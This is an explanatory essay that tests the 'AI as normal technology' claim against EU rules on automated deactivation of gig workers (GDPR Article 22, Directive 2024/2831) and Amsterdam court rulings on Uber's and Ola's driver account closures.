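# Do human review rules for gig workers show that institutions slow high-stakes AI?

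## What does the normal-technology view claim about law, and why test it on gig work?

Platform work is paid work that people get through an app or a website, and its best-known kinds are ride-hailing and food delivery. An Uber driver or a DoorDash courier receives job offers in the app and has a few seconds to accept or decline each one. The companies usually treat these workers as self-employed, and many workers never meet a manager because software does most of a manager's job. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work* calls this algorithmic management and defines it as automated rules that replace human supervision in assigning work, monitoring performance and imposing discipline. Ratings can be hard for workers to follow. According to *Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, these systems evaluate workers by continually comparing them with other workers,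 rather than by checking their work against a set list of duties. A courier's standing could therefore fall even if she kept doing the job in the same way.

The harshest penalty is deactivation, in which the company blocks the worker's account either temporarily (a suspension) or for good (a permanent deactivation). Both immediately stop the worker's income from that company, because jobs arrive only through the account.

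A hypothetical driver who has worked for the same app for three years opens it after lunch and finds a notice that the company has suspended her for suspected fraud. A program had matched two of her morning trips to a pattern of faked journeys, but a passenger had cancelled and rebooked. Nobody at the company has looked at the trips, and the notice does not identify them. She can write to a support address, but until somebody answers she earns nothing and still has to make her car payments.

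European law has restricted decisions like this one since 2018. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits consequential decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work goes further, and member states must write it into their own law by 2 December 2026. Such rules can require a human decision, where a person must decide before the block takes effect, or human review, where a person must re-examine the decision afterwards, usually because the worker has asked.

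Whether such rules do anything matters in practice to drivers, and it also bears on a wider argument about how fast AI will spread. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it, and that people and organisations will stay in control of it. They contrast this with the view of AI as a coming superintelligence. They present their position as a worldview, not a proven thesis, and describe their predictions as the median outcome.

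The argument relies largely on separating the invention of a method from its use. A laboratory can produce a better model in months. Somebody then has to build a product on it, and firms, hospitals and courts have to adopt the product and rearrange their work around it. The two authors call this last stage diffusion and think its speed is limited regardless of progress in the laboratories. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, list laws and norms among these limits, alongside safety, learning curves and organisational change.

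### The argument about highly consequential tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI diffuses most slowly in highly consequential tasks. One reason is that when a model is complex and hard to interpret, its developers cannot foresee all the conditions in which it will be used, so testing misses some errors. Their example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in real use would often happen only after someone had spotted the sepsis.

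From this and their earlier research, they conclude that "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already exist in highly consequential tasks and are "often enforced through regulation". Their two examples are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medical devices, and the EU AI Act, which puts strict requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. They even find credible the complaint that regulation of high-risk AI is too heavy. So they predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in such tasks.

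"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that as new consequential uses of AI appear, "we can and must regulate them". It cites the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part in that sudden collapse in US share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

"AI as Normal Technology" is worded more carefully than a summary suggests. It describes the evidence as "consistent with" strong limits, calls for more empirical work, and names safety as a major reason for the lag in adoption, with regulation as a frequent means of enforcement. It later reports seeing no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks "even in the absence of regulation". This supports its general case but complicates the part about law, because if adoption is slow where no law applies, slow adoption under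 a law does not show that the law caused it.

The examples also differ in whether they show institutions slowing adoption. The FDA can keep a device off the market until the maker has shown that it works. Circuit breakers came after automated trading had already spread, and they left the trading algorithms in place. The Epic case also fits awkwardly, because outsiders caught the problem but the tool did not spread slowly. Epic released it in 2017, and hundreds of American hospitals took it up over the next five years. The company withdrew the one-size-fits-all version after Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent evaluation in 2021 and a series of news reports followed.

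In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan still list the need to "navigate regulation" among the things that stand between a new AI capability and its economic effects. They also concede that the US federal government is not good at ordinary policymaking. This suggests that regulation will slow AI more in some countries than in others, depending on how well their institutions work.

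### What has spread slowly, and what has not

The claim draws on earlier research in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023). Predictive optimization is the paper's term for using machine learning to predict a future outcome and then using the prediction to make a decision about an individual. In the paper's example, a college does this if it uses a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, because that is a hand-written rule. Using a model to copy admissions officers' past choices doesn't count either, because the model doesn't predict a future outcome.

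The team went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and listed 47 applications. It then chose eight especially consequential ones to study closely, including a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, one that screens families for child maltreatment and one that scores job applicants. It argued that such systems share flaws that better engineering cannot easily remove, and that developers should have to justify them.

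Two years later, Narayanan and Kapoor used the same list for a different purpose, to argue that AI diffusion in the fields it covers lags decades behind innovation. They grant that these applications, "about 50" in the essay's count, have proliferated, but stress that the methods are old. Most of the systems use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small number of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

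On this evidence, complex models spread slowly, but automated decisions have spread quite well. Wang and colleagues quote the lender Upstart as saying that it fully automates 73% of its loans, and the makers of the life-insurance tool Velogica as saying that human underwriters handle fewer than 5% of applications. Both figures are sales claims, but they show what the vendors thought was worth advertising. The 2023 paper includes the complaint that predictive optimization proliferated "so quickly" that people came to see it as part of the social order. Someone who had read only the 2025 essay might not expect that from two of its authors. The two statements are compatible if the paper's is about decisions and the essay's is about models.

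The list is also a poor measure of speed of any kind. It counts types of application, not how many organisations use them. An application could qualify with just a real-world example, a data set or contest on the website Kaggle, or a mention in an academic paper as a possible use. The team coded its sources in March 2022 and again in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, so the absence of transformers from the list is weak evidence about 2025 and weaker evidence about 2026.

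This leaves two claims that are easy to confuse. The narrow claim is that organisations are slow to bring complex models into consequential tasks, and the broad one is that institutions, including law, slow the transfer of consequential decisions from people to machines. The list gives some support to the narrow claim. The broad claim rests more on the FDA, the AI Act, the Flash Crash and the paper's prediction that human control will stay central. Only the broad claim matters for the suspended driver, because it makes no difference to her whether a neural network or three lines of code closed her account.

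Evidence from platforms can therefore test the broad claim, but mostly not the narrow one. For example, a rule that removes every driver whose rating falls below 4.6 would not count as predictive optimization, because nobody trained a model to produce it. A fraud detector that evaluates past trips would probably not count either. If platforms turn out to remove thousands of people using simple rules, that would weaken the idea that high stakes and legal limits together keep humans in charge of such decisions, but it would not affect the remark about old statistical methods.

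### Why platform work is a useful test

Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss platform work. They mention Uber only for its former self-driving unit, whose poor safety culture hurt it in the market. They did not propose applying their claim to deactivation, and they might resist it, because the relevant passage of their essay has a heading about "safety-critical areas" and a blocked account is a different kind of harm from a crash or a missed diagnosis.

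That objection is weaker than it looks, because most of the essay's evidence is not about physical danger either. Insurance pricing, criminal risk scores and child-maltreatment screening are administrative decisions with serious results for the people concerned. The essay also describes automated decision-making in insurance, benefits and hiring as highly consequential, and cutting somebody off from paid work is a similar kind of decision. None of the eight case studies that Wang and colleagues picked comes from platform work, but the tool for scoring job applicants is closely related, since it affects who gets paid work in the way that deactivation affects who keeps it.

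Platforms also avoid most of the other limits on how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants a diagnostic model has to buy it, train staff, change routines and persuade sceptical doctors. A platform writes its own software, already holds the data, has no old department of human supervisors to dismantle, and can change how it suspends drivers across a country with an update. If something still holds automation back in this setting, law is one of the likeliest of the few remaining explanations. But the absence of other limits also makes platforms unusual, which limits how far any result carries over to hospitals or courts.

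Narayanan and Kapoor attribute past races to the bottom on safety, in industries such as mining, meatpacking and steamboats, to companies' ability to push the cost of accidents onto others. Regulation ended the races by making the companies pay. They give social media as a case that has gone badly, because market forces were not enough and regulators were slow, partly because researchers still cannot agree on which harms to attribute to the recommendation algorithms. With deactivation, as in transport, attribution is easy, because the driver knows exactly which company blocked her. But as with social media, the harm falls mostly on others. The driver bears nearly all of it when the company makes a mistake, while the company can often send the next passenger to somebody else. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about regulation, law ought to make a visible difference here, and in Europe it has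 had eight years to do so.

### Three ways law can act as a brake

"Slow" is too vague to check against court files and company reports. Law can act on an automated decision in at least three ways. Prevention stops or delays the decision, so the driver's account stays open until a person has looked at the two trips. Redesign adds people to a process that is already running, so the program still flags the driver, but an employee now has to confirm the suspension. Correction lets the suspension take effect and reverses it later if it was wrong.

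| Brake | Evidence for it in platform work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A platform drops a type of automatic deactivation, or keeps it out of countries that restrict it | Platforms go on blocking accounts automatically, or do so more often, while the restriction applies |
| Redesign | Staff have the time, information and authority to disagree with the software, and sometimes do | Staff approve almost everything within seconds, or the company renames a step and changes nothing else |
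| Correction | Workers whom the platform removed by mistake get their accounts and lost pay back quickly | Few workers can appeal, replies are templates, or the account returns months later |

Prevention most closely matches a prediction of slow diffusion, but it is the hardest to observe. Companies rarely announce systems that their lawyers persuaded them not to build. Ride-hailing apps already ran on software when the GDPR took effect, so there is no delayed launch to find. The remaining evidence would be withdrawals, or features that a company offers elsewhere but not in Europe.

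When companies redesign a system to include human review, the difficulty is making the review good, and Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves sceptical that it will be. They think that requiring a person to approve every machine decision removes most of the benefits of automation, so either the person becomes a "rubber stamp" or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, and monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong. They also object to laws that only distinguish fully automated decisions from all others, because a company with good intermediate oversight then carries the same burden as a company with none. The GDPR makes roughly this distinction. Empty reviews on gig platforms would therefore support their warning about such rules, but would still count against the claim that institutions slow consequential automation, because a rule that produces only empty reviews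 has not slowed anything.

Correction does not directly slow diffusion, since the software decides just as many cases as before. It fits better with what the two authors call resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm when it comes. It could still slow diffusion indirectly by raising costs. Wang and colleagues argue that a proper appeals process reduces the savings that make automation attractive, because somebody has to explain the decision, disclose the data and re-examine the case. In their view, none of their eight systems offered a satisfactory process. They also note that life insurers with automated underwriting found appeals harder to resolve because there was no original decision-maker to ask. A platform that had to pay for a careful review and for lost earnings after every mistake would have a reason to automate fewer removals. If it pays for neither, correction helps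 the individual driver without changing the system.

The usual measure of correction is the reinstatement rate, the share of deactivated workers who get their accounts back. It depends heavily on whether the denominator is all removals or only appeals. If a platform removes 1,000 drivers, 100 of them appeal, and 50 return, the rate is 5% of removals but 50% of appeals. With either denominator, a high rate could mean that review works or that the first decisions were bad.

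Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, with regulation in a supporting role, because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. A platform might therefore employ human reviewers because it loses money when it removes good drivers, not because the law requires them. Showing that the law made a difference requires a comparison, such as the same company before and after a court ruling, or its practices in countries with and without the rule. If the company uses reviewers equally in both cases, the law is probably not the reason.

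## What do the European rules require a human to do?

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a company that uses software to block workers' accounts has broadly two options. It can have a member of staff make each decision, in which case the GDPR's special rule on automated decisions does not apply. Or, where one of three exceptions covers the case, it can let the software decide and have somebody re-examine the decision if the worker objects. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) removes this choice by requiring a person to make every decision to block an account, and it also gives many workers a right to a review afterwards.

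For the worker, the main difference between a human decision and human review is whether she can keep earning while the company investigates. If a person has to decide before the company blocks her, a courier suspected of fraud keeps taking jobs until somebody has looked at her case, and the company bears the risk that she is committing fraud. If the company owes her only a review, the block takes effect at once and she earns nothing until the review is over, even if she did nothing wrong.

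### When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly" affects them. Although the article is worded as a right, data protection authorities treat it as a ban, so a company can break it even if the worker never complains. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian labour interests in Brussels, also describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions.

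The preamble to the GDPR gives two examples of such decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Closing a courier's account for good is much like rejecting a job applicant, so it almost certainly qualifies. Whether a short suspension qualifies is less clear. In 2017 the EU's national data protection authorities drafted joint guidelines on Article 22. Under that draft, an effect had to be more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention, according to the law firm Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. A ten-minute block on a quiet afternoon might not meet that standard, but a block of several days probably would.

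Article 22's protection does not depend on the technique a company uses, so it can cover a simple rating threshold as well as a trained model. This makes it directly relevant to the broad claim about institutions.

Most of the difficulty in applying Article 22 comes from the word "solely". A company cannot avoid the article by paying somebody to click "approve". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The decision still counts as solely automated. To make it a human decision, the employee needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and she should consider all the relevant data. AEPD also expects the company to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its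 data-protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of processing personal data.

This guidance doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a case or how often they should disagree with the software. Almost seven years after the GDPR took effect, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Courts have had to develop their own tests.

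### The three exceptions, and the safeguards that come with them

Even when a decision meets both conditions, Article 22(2) allows it in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the company;
- an EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Platforms will probably find the contract exception the most useful. A company could argue that it has to lock suspicious accounts within seconds, because a thief who has taken over a courier's account could withdraw her earnings before an employee reviewed the case. But data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly and don't accept speed or efficiency alone as a justification. The argument is also much weaker for permanently closing an account that is already locked, because an employee then has time to review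 the case.

The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring and the security and reliability of a service as purposes for which a law may authorise solely automated decisions. Suspected fraud is not an exception by itself, because a legislature must first pass such a law. Consent is a doubtful basis for these decisions because a worker who refuses it may lose the job.

If a company relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance for the worker to give her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Human intervention here means reviewing a decision the software has already made. Under the 2017 guidelines, as Hunton describes them, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the worker has added. A reviewer who looked only at the software's file would therefore not meet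 this standard.

Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A company can base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or when a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards either way. The GDPR also treats biometric data used to identify somebody as sensitive, so the rule matters for platforms that ask couriers for a selfie and block them when the software fails to match their face.

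Article 22 does not require the company to unlock the account during the review, and it sets no deadline. Under Article 12(3), companies have one month to tell people what they have done about a request, and they can add two more months for complex or numerous requests. A courier could therefore wait three months without the company missing the deadline. Article 22 also does not list a right to an explanation of the individual decision. That right appears in the preamble, which helps interpret the articles but does not bind companies as they do.

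Meaningful human involvement also removes the worker's right to contest the decision under Article 22, because the article no longer applies if an employee really did decide. The employee may have made a better decision than the machine would have, but could still be wrong.

Platforms that have blocked accounts automatically since 2018 have not necessarily broken the law, because they may have had a valid exception and a proper review process. In that case, continued automatic blocking would show that the rule was permissive rather than that companies ignored it. It would still be evidence against the claim that law slows high-stakes AI by preventing its use.

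The exceptions could also widen. AK Europa warned in February 2026 that the European Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A draft compromise among the member states left that change out, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

### What the company must tell workers under the GDPR

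A worker can hardly contest a decision if she doesn't know that software made it. Articles 13, 14 and 15 therefore require companies to disclose that they make the kind of automated decisions Article 22 covers. Companies must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the decisions' significance and expected consequences for the person.

The three articles differ mainly in timing. Under Article 13, a company that collects data from the worker herself, for example when she signs up, must inform her then. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as customer complaints, and normally gives the company up to a month to inform her. Article 15 lets her ask for information at any time and also entitles her to a copy of her data. If the company has accused a driver of faking trips, her copy might include the trip records behind the accusation. The copy must not harm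 the rights and freedoms of others, and a company could cite that limit to withhold the name of a customer who complained.

### What the Directive adds

The Directive defines automated decision-making systems much more broadly than the GDPR defines solely automated decisions. Article 2(1)(i) covers systems that take *or support* decisions that significantly affect people doing platform work, including decisions about recruitment, job offers, pay, working time and the restriction, suspension or termination of accounts. A company therefore cannot avoid the Directive's rules by having an employee review the software's decisions, even if the employee reviews them properly. Most of the rules on algorithmic management also cover self-employed people. The rules take effect only through each member state's own law.

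Some of the rules restrict what data the software can process. Article 7 prohibits platforms from using these systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not use them to predict whether she will join a union or exercise another fundamental right, to infer things like her health, religion or migration status, or to identify her by comparing her face with a database of many people. The preamble still allows a platform to compare her selfie with her own earlier photo, where the GDPR permits it. It also rules out workers' consent as a basis for processing their data, because they often cannot refuse without suffering for it. This is stricter than the GDPR, which allows consent as an exception.

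Article 9 specifies in more detail what the GDPR calls the "logic involved". Platforms must disclose the main parameters of a decision-making system and their relative importance, how a worker's data or behaviour influences the decisions, and the grounds for blocking an account or refusing pay. They must give workers this information in writing by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. They must also give workers' representatives a detailed version before they start using the system.

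Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to supervise the software, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform cannot dismiss or discipline them for doing so, even if they reinstate more couriers than their manager would like. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights or that there is a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, and may have to change the system or stop using it. These provisions correspond to redesign.

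Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other equally harmful decision. According to the preamble, restricting an account includes limiting access to job offers, so the rule could cover a courier who can still log in but receives hardly any orders. On paper, the rule prevents software from making these decisions, and unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts, consent or fraud.

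Article 10(5) is only one sentence long and doesn't say how carefully the person must decide. The requirements of competence, training and authority formally apply to staff who oversee and evaluate the system. A court would probably not accept an employee who approves everything without reading it, but it would have to interpret the article to reach that result.

Under Article 11, a worker can get an oral or written explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do that job. If the platform blocks her account or refuses her pay, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can also request a review, and the platform then has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply.

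If the decision infringed the worker's rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct it within two weeks, or to pay adequate compensation if it can't. The platform must also take steps to avoid similar decisions. In the text published in the Official Journal in November 2024, the two weeks for correction start when the platform adopts the decision, but the two weeks for the reply start when the worker requests a review. A courier who asks for a review ten days after a block could receive a timely reply ten days after the deadline for correcting the mistake.

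A larger limitation is that, under Article 11(5), none of Article 11 applies to "business users" as defined in Regulation (EU) 2019/1150, an earlier law on fairness for businesses that sell through online platforms. These are, roughly, people and companies that offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade. Some self-employed drivers and couriers may qualify, and would then have to rely on the earlier law to get reasons for a decision and have it reviewed. They would keep the human decision required by Article 10(5), which has no such exclusion. The Digital Omnibus proposal would repeal the 2019 regulation, which makes their position harder to predict.

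### The two laws side by side

| | GDPR | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects (Art. 22(1)) | Human decision: blocks and equally harmful measures (Art. 10(5)). Explanation: any decision that software takes or supports (Art. 11(1)) |
| Who decides? | Software may, if a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it (Art. 22(2)) | A human being (Art. 10(5)) |
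| When must a person act? | After the decision, if the worker asks (Art. 22(3)) | Before the block, and again if the worker asks for a review (Arts. 10(5) and 11(2)) |
| How fast? | One month to respond, or up to three in complex cases (Art. 12(3)) | Reasons by the day the block takes effect; reply to a review request within two weeks (Art. 11(1) and (2)) |
| Who must prove what? | The company must be able to show that it complies. A worker who claims compensation must show a breach and damage; the company avoids liability if it proves that it was not responsible (Art. 82) | The GDPR's rules continue to apply. If a worker shows facts that suggest retaliation for using her rights, the platform must prove another reason (Art. 23(3)) |
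| Which sanction? | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Art. 83(5)); compensation (Art. 82) | The same maximum fine for breaches of Arts. 7 to 11 (Art. 24(1)); national penalties (Art. 24(5)); compensation (Art. 18) |

The entries on proof matter because the company holds nearly all the evidence. Article 21 of the Directive requires member states to let courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material. A court could order the platform to hand over the log that records who opened the courier's file and for how long. However, the Directive does not require platforms to prove in every dispute that a person made the decision. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a suitable non-profit body complain or sue on the courier's behalf, and Article 19 of the Directive extends this kind of help to workers' representatives.

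### One courier's week under both laws

Suppose a food-delivery platform's software flags a courier for fraud on Monday, locks her account at once and closes it on Friday. It flags her because her phone's location data suggests that she marked three meals as delivered without going to the addresses, when in fact her phone had lost its signal inside large apartment blocks. Suppose also that her country has copied the Directive into its own law word for word, and that she is not a business user.

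Even before Monday, the platform had to tell her under the GDPR that software could block her account, and roughly how. Under the Directive, it had to tell her by her first working day which grounds lead to a block and which data count most. It could use her location during deliveries, but not her location on her days off or her private messages to other couriers.

On Monday morning the software flags her. If the flag only puts her name on a list for an employee to check, neither law requires a human decision yet. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, because nothing significant has happened to her. The Directive's rules on information and oversight do apply, since the flag supports a decision about her account.

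A second later the software locks the account, and the two laws treat this step differently. Under the GDPR, the lock is solely automated, and losing several days' income is probably a significant effect, so the platform needs an exception. It will probably argue that the contract made an immediate lock necessary, and she can answer that three missing location signals were not an emergency. If the platform wins, it must give her a human review if she asks for one, but it can keep her locked out in the meantime.

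Under the Directive, the lock breaks Article 10(5) immediately, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable. An employee should have looked at the flag and decided before the lock took effect. The platform could still act quickly, but only if it had staff on duty. It must also give her written reasons by the end of Monday. If an employee confirms the lock on Tuesday, that may make it easier to justify from then on, but the software still made Monday's decision.

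On Tuesday she writes to the platform, explains the lost signal and asks for a review. The GDPR gives the platform a month to respond, with a possible extension of two months. The Directive gives it two weeks from Tuesday, and she can speak to a contact person about the evidence in the meantime. If the lock infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks from Monday, a day before its reply is due.

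On Friday, the legal requirements depend on how the platform closes the account. If the software does it alone, the platform again needs an exception under the GDPR, and urgency is now a weak argument because the account has been locked for four days. The closure also breaks Article 10(5) of the Directive. If an employee approves a list of forty closures without opening the files, each decision still counts as solely automated under the GDPR. The platform might claim that a human made the decision for the purposes of the Directive, and a court would have to decide whether her click was enough.

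Now suppose a platform employee reads the courier's message, checks the three deliveries, doesn't believe her explanation and so closes the account. Article 22 does not apply, so the courier can't use it to contest the closure, but she can still request her data under Article 15. Friday's closure meets the Directive's requirement for a human decision, but does not retrospectively meet it for Monday. Because the software supported the decision, the platform must also send the courier written reasons by Friday and reply within two weeks if she asks for another review. If the courier is legally an employee, the ordinary national rules on dismissal also apply.

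If the platform finally accepts that her phone had lost its signal, the Directive requires it to restore her account where its decision infringed her rights, and to take steps to avoid repeating the mistake. She can claim compensation for her lost income under Article 18 of the Directive, or under Article 82 of the GDPR if the platform also broke that law. She can also complain to the data protection authority, which can fine the platform. If the authority does not update her on her complaint within three months, she can take the authority to court under Article 78 of the GDPR.

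## What have drivers won in court?

Drivers from Britain and Portugal tested Article 22 of the GDPR in court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They won information about the company's software and a strict standard for what counts as human involvement. They mostly did not win their work back, and the only order to reopen accounts came in a case that Uber failed to defend. None of these rulings required Uber to change its general process for blocking drivers.

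Two organisations supported the drivers: the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that helps workers obtain their data. The most relevant case began in October 2020, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Four drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon had lost their accounts because Uber suspected them of fraud. They denied it, and the union said nobody had reported the supposed fraud to the police, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*.

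In two related cases, ten Uber drivers and three drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, mainly wanted to see what data the companies held on them and how the software used it.

### The first rulings, in March 2021

The Amsterdam District Court decided all three cases on 11 March 2021 and accepted Uber's explanation on the main question. Uber said that its software only flags possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigates using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members of the team must agree before Uber closes an account. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the court relied on this explanation when it found meaningful human intervention. Article 22 therefore did not apply to the four closures.

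But two employees could follow the procedure Uber described and still agree with every flag. A driver could not find out whether they had, because Uber held the records. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the drivers' organisations complained that they now had to show that software alone had made a decision before they could demand transparency about it. The complaint is reasonable, because drivers needed the information to prove that they were entitled to it.

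The court ordered Uber to give two of the four drivers the data behind its fraud accusations but awarded no damages, Vice reported.

In the Uber data case, the court refused most of the ten drivers' requests, according to the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati in *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*. The court also decided that automatically matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22.

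The Ola drivers did better. The court told Ola to be more open about the data behind suspensions and wage penalties, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021). The court also required Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), two legal researchers at Radboud University, describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

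### Six drivers win by default

Two weeks earlier, on 24 February 2021, the same court had ruled for six drivers in a separate case without hearing from Uber. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a law blog at Leiden University, reproduce part of the judgment. The court declared that the fraud accusations, the ending of the drivers' contracts and the closing of their accounts were solely automated decisions.

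The court gave Uber one week to reopen the accounts and set a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay. It also awarded the six drivers more than €100,000 in compensation, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reported that the penalty was capped at €150,000, which it would have reached after 30 days.

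Uber said in April that it had only just learned of the case. It told ITV News that the union's lawyers had not followed the proper procedure (*Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, disagreed, saying bailiffs had delivered both the summons and the judgment to Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

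Uber said it would ask the court to set the judgment aside. The press reports from that spring stop at that announcement, so they show that six people had a reinstatement order, but not whether any of them drove for Uber again.

The default judgment is also weak evidence about how Uber made its decisions. When a defendant doesn't appear, a Dutch court grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded. Nobody checked the drivers' account of the software or examined what Uber's staff had done.

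### How the appeal court tested the review in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did examine it, in its 4 April 2023 rulings on the appeals in the three cases from March 2021. By then the deactivation case involved four drivers, the Uber data case six and the Ola case three, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint.

Uber's defence in the deactivation case was much the same as before. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the operational risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's output. The team worked in Kraków, Poland, and Uber claimed that it had investigated every case by hand, according to *April 2023*, a case summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on work and pay.

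The court readily found the closures serious enough for Article 22, because the drivers could no longer work through the app and Uber had ended their contracts. It also found that Uber had not properly disputed profiling three of the four drivers, which means using their data to assess things like their reliability and behaviour.

Uber offered little evidence about the human part of the decision. It did not explain how the employees in Kraków had influenced the result. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side, and Uber's messages to them had not specified what they had done wrong. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had temporarily blocked a driver and then used a conversation with the driver to decide whether to make the block permanent.

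The court concluded that Uber had not shown the manual investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three decisions therefore counted legally as fully automated, and Uber had infringed Article 22.

The remaining driver lost. Uber said that it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough. The court was strict about evidence, but a company may not need much of it. A platform could interview a driver for ten minutes and then do what the software suggested. Even so, an interview takes more staff time than clicking "approve", so a company that interviewed every suspect would have to slow down or hire more people.

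ADCU later wrote in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the court had found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act". This slightly overstates the ruling, because the court found only that Uber had failed to show the review was more than that. It did not establish how carefully the people in Kraków worked. The accounts had also been closed by October 2020, so the judgment is evidence about Uber's practice then, not in 2023.

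The result is clearer than who had to prove what. Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023) cite Article 150 beside the appeal judgment and include the question of whether the court partly reversed the burden of proof.

The court may not have formally reversed the burden of proof. According to BDK Advokati, it objected that Uber had not explained the human role in enough detail. The drivers still had to allege that software had made the decisions, but Uber could not defeat that allegation with a general denial, because only Uber knew what had happened in Kraków. In practice this helps drivers nearly as much as a formal reversal would. In 2021 Uber could win by describing its usual procedure, but in 2023 it had to provide information about the individual cases.

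WageIndicator's account of the reasoning agrees with the other sources, but its last paragraph states that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. The district court concluded this in 2021, but the appeal court overturned that finding for three of the drivers. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, confirms the reversal. Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, also records that the court rejected Uber's argument about human reviewers.

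WageIndicator also seems to have the wrong case number for the deactivation judgment, which it labels ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), an annotation of all three judgments, says the court refused one driver's request in number 793, which fits the case of the driver whom Uber had interviewed.

### What Uber had to explain

The finding about Kraków mattered mainly because it gave the three drivers a right to information. Lawyers disagree about which decisions Article 15 of the GDPR covers. The appeal court read it narrowly, so a driver can ask about the software's logic only if the decision was solely automated and had serious effects. The court therefore had to decide whether the human review was real before it could decide what Uber had to tell the drivers.

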